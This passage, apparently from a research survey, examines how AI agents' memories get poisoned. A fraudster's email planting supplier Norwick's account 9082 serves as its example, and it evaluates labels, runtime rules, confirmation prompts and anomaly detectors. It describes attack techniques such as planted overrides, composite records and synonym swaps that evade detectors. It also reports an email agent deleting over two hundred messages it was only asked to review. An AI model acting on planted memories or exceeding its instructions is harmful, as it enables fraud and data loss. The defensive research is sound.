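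This test covers tools that confirm an untrusted value, but a compromised tool can also supply the value itself. Suppose an intruder controls the accounting software and makes it return 9082 when the agent asks for Norwick's account. If no untrusted memory mentions that number, step 2 of TMA-NM's procedure allows the payment without requiring two sources. The fraudster therefore has a better chance of success without sending the email. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk. The firewall would still require the user's confirmation, and PerMIT would still display the number for approval.

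A tool can return untrusted text without being compromised. For example, a clerk might have copied the fraudster's email into a "remarks" field in the accounting software. The agent's request to the software contains nothing untrusted, so a rule that checks only the inputs would trust the whole reply, including the email. Fei and colleagues avoid this by deciding whether to trust each field separately, so a trusted tool's reply can include untrusted text.

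Another weakness of step 2 is that it allows the action whenever the software fails to connect the value to an untrusted memory. The software might miss the connection if, for example, the agent assembles an account number from fragments in several notes. Louck leaves this problem to future work. Hu and colleagues use a safer default, giving a value the lowest trust if the software can't trace it.

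A user can also hide the email's origin by accident. An employee might paste it into the chat and write "Norwick has sent new details, please update our records." Fei and colleagues explicitly count pasted text as the user's own words, and TMA-NM presumably would too, since it labels content by channel. PerMIT stores pasted text as untrusted, but this works only if the software can tell pasting from typing, and it fails if the employee retypes the number.

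None of these checks applies if the agent only answers a question. An employee might ask for Norwick's account number, hear 9082 and make the payment through the bank's website. Louck reports that false answers remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM, which is designed to restrict only actions. PerMIT offers more protection because the agent can't read the note until someone approves it, but a mistaken approval removes that protection. Hiding all untrusted memories would be a poor remedy because many are true. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that a trust label records the channel a memory came through, so software can assign it without knowing whether the content is accurate. Norwick's genuine notice in April and the fraudster's email in March both come from outside, so they get the same label.

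## Showing source labels to the model or enforcing them in software

Once the office's software has labelled the note about account 9082 as coming from an outside email, it can show the label to the model and let the model decide what to do, or the software can check the label before making a payment. Showing the label is simpler, but it protects the office only if the model acts on the label.

### Six models in one simulated office

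Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, compared the two approaches on six models from four companies, including Meta's open Llama. Each run simulates 60 sessions of a back-office assistant that handles payout accounts, billing contacts and report recipients for twenty invented companies. The user states 20 details early on, and 15 genuine details arrive only in outside documents. Outside documents also contain 30 planted items, and a request that depends on each one follows 1 to 40 sessions later. Five runs give 150 planted items per model, of three kinds in equal numbers:

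- An extra action is a standing instruction to copy material to an outside address.
- An override contradicts a value the user has stated.
- A gap filler supplies a value the user never gave.

In the first condition, which has no defence, memories carry no source labels. In the second, the runtime marks the user's statements as trusted and marks anything the model writes after reading an outside document in that session as untrusted. The model sees these labels but can ignore them.

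In the third condition, the runtime also enforces rules. It never merges trusted and untrusted memories, it chooses the user's value over any other, and it doesn't let an untrusted memory start an action. If a payment or other consequential action would use an untrusted value, the runtime shows the user the value and its source and asks for confirmation. The simulated user always approves a correct value and approves a planted one 10% of the time.

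The table shows how many planted items the undefended models saved, and how many later caused a wrong action in each condition.

| Model | Saved | No defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
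| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Without a defence, most of the difference between models comes from what each one saved. The five models other than Llama saved something from only 34 of 290 documents with blunt wording such as "Ignore the earlier setting", but from 132 of 250 that just stated a new value, as the fraudster's email to the office does. Caution also led models to leave out genuine information. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts that arrived from outside, and Claude Haiku saved three.

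Labels alone were nearly enough for four models. Llama's poor result may be partly because it dates from 2025, but GPT-6.1 Terra is recent and still let 15% of planted items through. When software enforced the rules, the simulated user had approved every remaining failure.

### When there is nothing trusted to choose

When a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it chose the trusted one in all 990 cases, even when the model was Llama. The labels failed for some models when they had only untrusted memories and were asked to act. Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku never used the untrusted value (0 of 566 cases), but GPT-6 Luna used it in 19 of 196 cases, GPT-6.1 Terra in 145 of 214 and Llama in 347 of 349.

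This is likely because a model choosing between two values can follow the label and still finish the task. With only one value, following the label means leaving the task unfinished and asking the user. The Norwick payment could easily be such a case. If the agent got the old account, 4417, from one of Norwick's emails, that memory is untrusted too, and the agent has no trusted number to use instead.

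Models also treated drafts differently from payments. Claude Sonnet used an untrusted value in 74 of 156 requests for a draft, but never for a payment. The difference is reasonable if someone checks the draft, but if an employee sends off a payment sheet containing 9082, the fraud still succeeds.

### What a label has to tell the model

The wording of a label also matters. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 350 pairs of conversation histories for *When Memory Becomes Authority*. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the user states the claim in only one of them. A good agent should act on the claim only if the user stated it. The table gives averages over seven models, which received the memory directly.

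| What the model saw | Acted without authority | Acted when authorised |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with its source in the wording | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source in the wording and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning made models act less often in both cases, so it didn't help them tell the cases apart. Naming the source in the sentence helped a little, and a separate label classifying the claim's authority helped far more. Even with the label, GPT-5.4 mini acted without authority 33.1% of the time when the sentence didn't name the source.

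These labels were correct by construction. In a test of the whole process, one model identified the message supporting each memory, and software assigned the label from that message's role. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while authorised ones stayed at about 40%. The rate of authorised actions was low partly because the agent had failed to save many of the claims.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that a looser kind of label had weaker effects. An access-control agent had a memory falsely stating that an employee was an administrator. Adding a note that the claim was unverified reduced the share of requests wrongly granted from 77% to 18% and 33% on two Claude models, but only to 71% on a Llama model, and had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or a Qwen model. These models are older than those in Motwani's study, and each figure is based on 15 constructed scenarios.

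An explicit instruction not to trust the memory stopped the agents from wrongly granting any requests. But when Kwon gave them a correct memory with the same instruction, they passed every request to a person, so the instruction prevented wrong grants only because the agents stopped deciding. Three of the models made every decision correctly once they could also check the memory against a reliable staff directory.

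A company can't assume that its model will respect labels, and an update may change how the model behaves. Rules kept as text can also disappear. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when it compacted its context. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review. A confirmation rule in the runtime would have survived the compaction.

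### The cost when nobody is attacking

Motwani repeated the runs without any planted items. The table shows the share of requests that each agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
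| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Enforcement lowered the share by 3 to 14 points, to 86% for all six models. They end at the same figure because of how Motwani built the workload. Each of the 15 genuine outside details requires one exchange with the user the first time an action depends on it, and 15 exchanges in 105 requests is 14%. Afterwards the runtime stores the value as the user's own statement. The proportion of requests that need an exchange therefore depends on how many different outside facts the agent needs, and it would fall over time in an office that pays the same suppliers for years.

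Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Claude Haiku ask the user for the detail, so the runtime never has to intervene. Llama doesn't ask, and it triggered about 10 confirmation prompts per 100 requests. It completed 96% of requests, counting confirmed ones as successes.

Labels without enforcement lowered the careful models' scores more, by up to 30 points for Gemini, because the runtime merges memories with different trust levels. Suppose the agent asks for Norwick's account and the user types 4417. At the next consolidation, the runtime merges this answer with an older note from an email and gives the combined memory the lower trust level. The agent then sees an untrusted value and asks again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user in this condition, 80 were about a detail the user had already supplied.

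An attacker's note can spoil the user's instructions in the same way. With planted items present, Claude Sonnet couldn't find the detail it needed in 12% of requests when it was only shown the labels, and in 2% when software enforced them. Some overrides probably succeeded because merging had removed the trusted value, though Motwani didn't trace individual cases. Zhan and colleagues tested a stricter version that gave every memory the lowest trust level of any source in the batch, and authorised actions fell to 5.1%.

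Untrusted memories also expired after 20 sessions in both defended conditions. Expiry limits how long a planted item can stay in memory before it takes effect, but it also removes genuine facts. Under enforcement, the necessary detail was missing in 1% to 4% of requests to Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Llama, compared with none without a defence. Once the user has confirmed a value, it no longer expires.

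After the model reads an outside document, Motwani's runtime treats everything it writes in that session as untrusted, which may affect more genuine facts than necessary. Labelling individual claims would probably affect fewer.

### Why TMA-NM reported no loss

Louck reported that TMA-NM, which fixes a memory's authority according to its origin, completed 100% of the legitimate actions that independent trusted sources had confirmed. This figure excludes other legitimate actions, which needed the user's approval. Louck treats that requirement as correct behaviour rather than lost utility.

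Motwani counts the same kind of interruption against the defence. The simulated office has no supplier register or bank service that could confirm an outside fact automatically. Leaving out the first use of each outside detail would raise Motwani's 86% to about 100%, so the two results are consistent about what the defence does.

The effect on an office depends on how often it has other sources to consult. In a separate test, task completion fell from 96% to 77% when Louck removed TMA-NM's mechanism that lets confirmed outside information authorise actions. When three sources were required instead of two, an action with only two had to wait for the user.

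### Removing or demoting untrusted memories

Software can discard untrusted memories instead of asking the user about them, but this can have worse results than asking. Cerruti and colleagues studied agents that keep a record of who may make purchases, change systems or trade. With no attacker involved, the agents made mistakes such as treating a supplier's category in an accounting system as permission to buy everything in that category.

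One defence kept a permission only if everyone it cited had the power to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the defence deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague who lacked that power. It also kept some permissions it should have removed, because they came from the right person but had the wrong scope or had since been withdrawn.

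Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages worked better. The average rate of unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones, though the model that wrote the memory had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit could fade quickly, as in one purchasing test where the unauthorised rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the misleading messages but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. With an attacker present, rebuilding would also make the model read the fraudster's email again.

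A search system can instead rank untrusted memories lower. *Utility Under Attack* tests a system that adds a trust score to each memory's similarity score. A trusted memory stays ahead of an untrusted one as long as

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} < \frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ is the untrusted memory's advantage in similarity, $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the weights on trust and similarity, and 0.7 is the difference between the two trust scores. With the default weights the limit was 0.175. False memories phrased like the question had an advantage of 0.32, so the ranking barely helped. Accuracy under attack was 31.7%, compared with 30.0% without it.

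A higher trust weight raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy under attack to 47.5%. But when there was no attack and the true answer came from an untrusted source, the same setting cut accuracy from 85.8% to 4.2%. Norwick's genuine notice in April would probably vanish from the search results in the same way. The paper argues that no weight can solve both problems, but it tested only these two settings. It suggests limiting how much of the retrieved context untrusted memories can fill, but doesn't test this.

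*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences, including a source check, on harmless conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, with margins of error of 2.4 to 4.6 points. The source check treated every message as the user's own and never blocked anything, so the result doesn't show whether source checks reduce accuracy when they do block something.

A defence can also remove memories for no good reason without lowering accuracy. In the same study, a model that judged each retrieved memory without seeing the question withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. A review of 50 of these removals found a good reason for only two. Most of the removals made no difference to the answer, which is why accuracy didn't fall.

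### The person at the confirmation prompt

Enforcing source labels in software leaves the hardest decisions to the user. The rules block extra actions and prefer the user's value to a planted override, so the user should only be asked to approve planted values that fill in details the request left out, which make up a third of the planted items. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the planted values instead of a tenth, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 4.7% to 15.3%.

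Real people may approve more than half. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. In one scenario, the user has allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy raw invoice data into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file.

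| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

More information helped, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The median decision time also rose, from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 with the linked version. A prompt showing that 9082 came from an email on 3 March should therefore work better than just asking whether to pay Norwick. But even the best prompt in this study let through more than twice the 10% that Motwani assumed.

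People also pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

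Anthropic used these results to promote an automatic check that replaces most prompts. The testers also had less to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so people may look more carefully at requests that seem important. An occasional question about a bank account could get more attention than the fiftieth routine command.

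Too many approval prompts can lead users to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI systems also weakens the skills people need to supervise them.

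Models that ask an open question avoid the confirmation prompt but still depend on the user to answer correctly. No attack on Claude Sonnet, Gemini or Claude Haiku succeeded under enforcement, however carelessly the simulated user handled confirmation prompts. But the simulated user always gave the right answer when these models asked for a detail. If a model asked a real employee for Norwick's account, the employee might copy 9082 from the fraudster's email. The runtime would then store it as the user's own statement, with no expiry date.

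### Attacks that do not adapt

Motwani used fixed, simply worded texts and didn't adjust them to any model or defence. This matters because in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections, several defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the generated ones succeeded at significant rates against most of those defences. CaMeL, which tracks untrusted data in software, gave the best protection overall but caused the largest loss of normal performance on four of the five models.

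Adaptive attacks would probably most affect the results that depend on a model's judgement about what to save and whether to respect a label. An attacker can't change the label, but can write a note that gives the model a reason to disregard it, for example by claiming that the finance team has already confirmed the account by phone. Such claims have no effect on enforced rules. Louck included texts written with knowledge of TMA-NM, some with forged confirmations, and none of 4,032 attempts across all styles succeeded. But the texts written with this knowledge weren't especially strong, since they worked on undefended agents only 22% of the time, compared with 44% for blatant attacks.

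An attacker who knows the rules would do better to target something the rules depend on, such as the person answering the prompt or the link between a value and its source. In Motwani's tests, that link was easy to follow because every statement in a document had a topic tag, which the runtime used to find the right memory. A real memory store searches by similarity, and its software may fail to connect the number in a payment to the email it came from.

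## Looking for unusual records and unusual behaviour

An anomaly detector scores each item by how suspicious it looks and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Source labels help only if the runtime has recorded where a memory came from and can connect that memory to the payment. An anomaly detector doesn't need either, so it can run on an old store whose records have no labels.

A detector can watch the text or embedding of a record, the pattern of writes (who saved how much, and when), or the agent's later actions. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item catches more attacks but also flags more clean items. Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means every poisoned item outranks every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.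 But an office has to accept or reject the fraudster's email when it arrives, using a threshold chosen in advance, and a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that this threshold will work.

### Records that match a question too well

A planted record has no effect unless the search returns it, so its embedding has to be close to the question the attacker is targeting. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, uses this closeness as the warning sign. Before saving a candidate record $c$, the software compares it with the set $H$ of recent queries:

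$$s(c) = \max_{q \in H} \cos(E(c), E(q)),$$

where $E$ is the embedding model. The software also scores a sample of records known to be clean, which gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. It rejects the candidate if $s(c) > \mu + \kappa\sigma$. Gowda's tests used 50 clean records and $\kappa = 2$. The tested version averages $s(c)$ with the candidate's mean similarity to all recent queries, which helps against records that are fairly close to many questions.

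The attacker has trouble hiding from this score because the search uses the same measure. Let $R$ be the similarity used to retrieve a record, and let the detector's score be $D = g(R)$ for some increasing function $g$. The chain rule gives $\nabla D = g'(R)\,\nabla R$, so any small shift of the embedding that lowers $D$ also makes the record less likely to be retrieved. This holds exactly for the maximum score and more loosely for the average that Gowda tested.

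Gowda also derives a condition under which detection is certain. Let $s_{adv}$ be the planted record's similarity to the victim's question, and $\bar{s}$ the highest similarity of any clean reference record to that question. The detector must catch the planted record if

$$s_{adv} - \bar{s} > \kappa\sigma + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a limit on the error in estimating the threshold. The proof assumes that the victim's question is already among the recent queries and is a typical one. The Norwick fraud doesn't meet the condition. A note giving the account as 9082 and one giving it as 4417 are about equally close to any question about Norwick's account, so the left-hand side is close to zero.

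In the main test, with 1,000 synthetic records in the store, the detector ordered records well but caught few attacks at its threshold.

| Attack | AUROC | Planted records caught |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 0.914 | 40% |
| InjecMEM | 0.816 | 20% |
| AgentPoison | 0.870 | 0% |

It raised no false alarms, and its true false-alarm rate is probably below 0.4%. It caught every AgentPoison record when Gowda calibrated it on queries containing the attacker's trigger phrase, but a defender wouldn't normally know that phrase. Each attack had only 5 to 15 planted records, and the MINJA figure rose as high as 100% under other test conditions.

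The guarantee covers gradual changes to an embedding, but real attackers change words. An attacker who knew the threshold replaced four or five words per record with synonyms and evaded the detector 80% to 100% of the time, without reducing retrieval. Embedding models give synonyms nearly identical embeddings, so the swaps barely affect the search, and a record just over the threshold needs only a tiny change to get under it. Adding a check on the spelling of the text raised detection of InjecMEM from 20% to 60%, but detection was only 40% after synonym swaps.

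Gowda also reports a combined defence that caught every attack without a false alarm. It gives half its weight to a hidden statistical mark that the defender puts in every legitimate record, and none to the MEMSAD score. Like a signature, the mark can't expose a false note that the agent itself saves.

### Filters on retrieved documents

With document collections, the software can run its checks after the search and before the model reads the results. TRIS, the system by Bin Munir and colleagues, puts three filters there:

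1. It embeds the retrieved documents again with a different model, sorts them into three clusters and keeps the largest.
2. It compares the question with the first 20 tokens of each document and drops documents that nearly repeat it.
3. It asks a language model whether each document contradicts what the model already believes. By default this runs only when the other two filters disagree.

With five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved documents, TRIS cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of copying it, the second filter caught almost nothing, and the success rate on Natural Questions was 32%. Running the third filter on every query reduced that rate to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each one.

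Clustering works best when the planted documents resemble one another. In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the planted documents more varied by drawing each one at random from three attacks, including PoisonedRAG and AuthChain. They found that planted and clean documents often had similar embeddings. Their filter drops documents that share too few words with the question, because they are probably irrelevant, and documents that share too many, because they are probably stuffed with copied text.

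ShieldRAG then drafts an answer from each remaining document and searches again for evidence on each answer, leaving out the documents it has already used. The language model combines the new evidence with its own knowledge. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the new evidence may also be poisoned, since it comes from the same collection.

Other filters look for text that seems to be there only to get a document retrieved. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, hide short stretches of a document one at a time and remove any stretch whose absence sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question. They also tested perplexity filters, which flag unpredictable text. These caught strings of odd tokens produced by optimisation, but not readable planted text.

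### A good ranking without a usable threshold

Many of these filters may perform well because of how researchers build the planted texts. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) identifies two shortcuts that a detector can take. PoisonedRAG copies the question into its planted texts, so a detector can look for the copy. In some test sets, the planted texts are also much shorter or longer than the clean ones, so a detector can succeed by counting words.

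These shortcuts can be enough for detection on their own. A detector that only checked for the copied question had an AUROC of 1.000 on PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions texts, and one that only measured length had the same AUROC on a set of medical documents.

Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. In eight, the planted texts verifiably contained the question, and in five others their length or repetition made them identifiable. Twelve of the 21 reported no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use in practice. The evaluation of TRIS is one of the eight, and the second TRIS filter looks for this copied question, though the evaluation also tested paraphrased versions.

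Kumar and Sahaym measured the effect by removing the shortcuts while keeping the false claims. They deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages and ran RAGuard, a published filter, on both versions. Separately, they padded short medical texts to a normal length with shuffled words and ran a detector they had trained themselves.

| Detector | Planted texts | AUROC | Missed at its own threshold |
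|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | With the copied question | 0.953 | 19.1% |
| RAGuard | Without it | 0.758 | 76.3% |
| Their own | Short | 1.000 | 0% |
| Their own | Padded to normal length | 0.953 | 98.6% |

The search still returned 93% of the passages without the copied question, so deleting it made the attack much harder to detect while reducing retrieval only slightly. The table also has two rows with an AUROC of 0.953, one for a detector that missed a fifth of the planted texts and one for a detector that missed nearly all of them. Reporting only the AUROC would make the two look equally good.

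The padded texts show how this can happen. The detector had learned to score short documents as more suspicious, so padding the planted documents lowered their scores. Suppose planted documents scored 0.99 before padding and clean ones scored 0.01, with a threshold of 0.5. If padding lowers the planted documents' scores to 0.02, they still rank above the clean ones, but none reaches the threshold.

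Moving the threshold can reduce the number of missed texts. With a threshold that allowed 5% of clean documents to be flagged, the detector missed 32.1% of the padded texts instead of 98.6%. In a similar test with ordinary prose as the padding, setting the threshold from the scores of clean documents reduced the misses from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. But when Kumar and Sahaym removed both the copied question and the difference in length, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, so no threshold would help. That version was also a weaker attack, since the search returned only 18% of the planted texts. By contrast, the search returned 96% of the texts made by editing a genuine medical passage so that only the key fact was false and matching its length, and the detector missed all of them.

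The shuffled words were a necessary control because padding with real sentences changes a document's content as well as its length. RAGuard missed 51.9% of the medical texts when they were padded with real sentences and none when they were padded with the same length of shuffled words, so length did not cause the failure.

Two other defences, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, worked about equally well whether or not the planted passages contained a copy of the question. When the search returned ten documents per question, TrustRAG's first stage removed 99.6% of the planted passages that contained the question and 98.0% of those that did not. Both defences look for groups of similar documents, and PoisonedRAG plants five similar passages per question. An attack that plants a single document, such as CorruptRAG, would give them no group to find. Removal can also leave the model without any documents.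 When the search returned only five documents and the planted passages contained the question, TrustRAG removed all five for 84 of 100 questions.

These results come from four collections with 40 test questions each, and Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt most of the defences. Their two shortcuts predicted fairly well which collections would produce inflated results, but were wrong about individual defences in 40 of 90 cases. A different type of model trained on the same features still caught all the padded medical texts, so not every detector fails in this way. Kumar and Sahaym recommend that researchers report misses and false alarms at the threshold they would deploy, describe how they built the planted texts, and check that any altered text still gets retrieved.

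### Records that do harm only together

A detector that scores records one at a time can also miss harm that depends on other records or on the agent's task, and better thresholds can't fix this. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 test cases at three levels. In the first and simplest, one record is plainly false. In the second, several records are harmless until the agent reads them together. In the third, a record has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the end-of-month report.

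In one software deployment case, the attacker spreads the attack over three conversations, first mentioning that there are two environments, then that the new one is faster, and finally giving its address. An agent that later looks for the fastest place to deploy combines the three statements and sends the company's code to the attacker. A fraudster could do the same with Norwick by saying in separate emails that the supplier has two accounts, that it prefers the newer one for large invoices, and that the newer one ends in 9082.

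Without a defence, the planted memories produced the attacker's result in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-5 had the highest rate of the ten models tested, so the more capable models weren't safer. Checking each record for consistency before saving it worked well against single false records but not reliably against the other two levels. Gao and colleagues argue that such a check must either accept the harmless-looking pieces or reject so much ordinary information that the memory becomes useless.

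They measure how records combine by removing them and running the model again. Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the response when record $i$ is missing, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the change when $i$ and $j$ are both missing. The interaction between the two is

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}.$$

Suppose each change is 1 if the wrong action disappears and 0 if it doesn't. If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, so $\Omega_{ij} = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If the records are two copies of the same false claim, removing only one changes nothing, so testing records one at a time would miss them. Removing both stops the attack, so $\Omega_{ij} = 0 + 0 - 1 = -1$.

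This method is useful for studying attacks, but it would take a lot of computation as a defence. Ten retrieved records form 45 pairs, and a full test takes 56 runs of the model for one request. A store of 1,000 records has 499,500 pairs, so the test has to come after the search has narrowed them down. Even then, testing pairs may miss an attack split into more than two pieces.

### Who wrote the records, and when

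An attacker who plants several records may leave a pattern in how they arrived. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) checks each batch of retrieved memories for signs of coordination: the same writers, a burst of writes, or writes made in similar circumstances. This check needs no language model. Clean batches pass straight through, and a language model judges the content of borderline ones.

Split-conformal prediction sets the judge's threshold using the scores of $N$ batches known to be clean. If future clean batches resemble those, the judge wrongly flags at most $\alpha + 1/(N+1)$ of them on average, where the operator chooses $\alpha$. In the tests this limit was about 8.2%. The method works with any language model as the judge because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

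Deshmukh and Das tested 12 attacks with four language models, three search systems and four datasets. Adding the check for coordination raised the median share of attacks caught from 30% to 100% and cut calls to the judge by 67.8%, while keeping false alarms within the limit. When the judge assessed the content of each entry separately, it caught nothing with a small Mistral model and 31% with a much larger Llama model.

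The check suits attacks that need many records. The fraudster's single email of 3 March would leave no pattern, and an attacker with several records to plant could send them weeks apart from different addresses. Ordinary work can also look coordinated. When the agent goes through a morning's email, it may save 20 notes in ten minutes, all under its own name, so the software would have to compare who sent the original emails as well as who saved the notes.

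### A retrieval followed by a send

If a false record gets past every check, the agent's later behaviour might still reveal it. Companies often log the tools an agent calls, so a monitor could look for suspicious sequences of calls without reading any memories. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studied one such sequence, in which an agent fetches something from memory and then sends an email. In the attack, a planted document leads the agent to save a rule for copying messages to an outside address. In a later session, the agent fetches the rule and follows it.

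The log contains this sequence only if the agent reads its memory by calling a tool. In some agents, the runtime searches the store itself and adds the results to the prompt, so there is no tool call to log. When the memory tool was the only way to reach the planted rule, a retrieval came before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. In a comparison using GPT-4.1, the detector flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent used a memory tool and none of the 57 when the runtime supplied the memory.

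This is close to a matter of logic, as Leong says, because an agent can't follow a rule it hasn't fetched. But an agent doing harmless work also has to fetch information before using it. In 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, the detector flagged 24.7% of those where checking memory was optional and 57.6% of those where the instructions required it. It flagged every harmless session that had a retrieval before a send.

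The false positive rate depended heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models usually checked memory before writing, and the detector flagged 76% to 100% of their harmless sessions. GPT-4.1 sent its emails without checking, so it was never flagged. But when it had a tool that searched by meaning instead of one that needed an exact key, it searched before sending in 82.5% of harmless sessions. A company could change the false positive rate by replacing its memory tool. The detector also flags agents for looking up facts before they act, which is usually what their users want.

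The sequence can occur even when an attack fails. In all 20 of their attack runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini fetched the planted rule and then sent an email, but never to the attacker.

An earlier version of the study recommended using the detector as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the company. Leong has withdrawn that recommendation and the claim that the detector was fit to deploy. The recipient check had looked perfect because all the harmless emails in the first test went to colleagues. In a new test with 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors, the detector and recipient check together flagged 45%.

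The detector's original AUROC of 0.99 had a similar problem. It came from comparing successful attacks with failed ones, without any ordinary sessions. The 2,520 sessions also contained only 22 combinations of the features the detector used, and a lookup table of those combinations did equally well.

### How many alarms are real

Let $\pi$ be the share of sends that are attacks, $T$ the share of attacks caught and $F$ the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

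$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose an office agent makes 1,000 sends, 10 of which are attacks. Leong's detector catches 98% of attacks, so nearly all 10 set off an alarm. At the detector's lowest false positive rate, about 245 of the 990 legitimate sends also set off an alarm, so only about 4% of the alarms are for attacks.

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
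|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 17% |
| 24.7% | 245 | 4% |
| 57.6% | 570 | 2% |

One attack in every hundred sends is a generous assumption. If one send in a thousand were an attack, 0.4% of alarms would be real at the 24.7% rate, so an employee would have to check about 250 alarms to find one fraud.

The same calculation applies to any detector. If 1% of batches were poisoned, and MemShield caught every attack but its false positive rate reached the 8.2% limit, about 11% of its alarms would be real. A larger share of MEMSAD's alarms would be real because its false positive rate is very low, but at the threshold in the table above it would miss most attacks.

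The harm from false alarms also depends on how the software responds to them. If it only compares the account number with the supplier register, 245 false alarms may cause almost no trouble. If it blocks the payment or calls an employee, they could make the agent useless.

### What better logs would change

A company can close the gap in the tool log by also recording the searches that the runtime performs. OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for software logs, already has separate entry types for retrieval and memory operations. If these are recorded, the log would show a monitor the fetch-then-send sequence in both kinds of agent.

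It would then see the harmless sequences too, so the false alarms would remain. The log would show that the agent read something and later sent something, but not whether what it read affected what it sent. For example, the agent might look up a meeting time and then pay an unrelated invoice.

Even small changes in a log can make a detector of this kind miss attacks. When Leong tested agents whose memory tool was called "memory_search" instead of "recall_fact", the trained detector caught none of 38 successful attacks by GPT-4.1. After the detector was set to treat the two names as equivalent, it caught 33.

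Recording the content of each call is more useful than recording only its name. In another test, Leong logged each save along with what the agent had saved. In all 37 attacks with a save followed by a send, the log showed that the agent had saved the attacker's text. The sequence alone couldn't have shown this, since a save followed by a send also appeared in 66.7% of harmless sessions.

For the payment of 24 March, the log would need to record which note the agent read, the email the note came from and the account number passed to the payment tool. A provenance check can then run even if the payment looks ordinary.

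## Checking memories against one another

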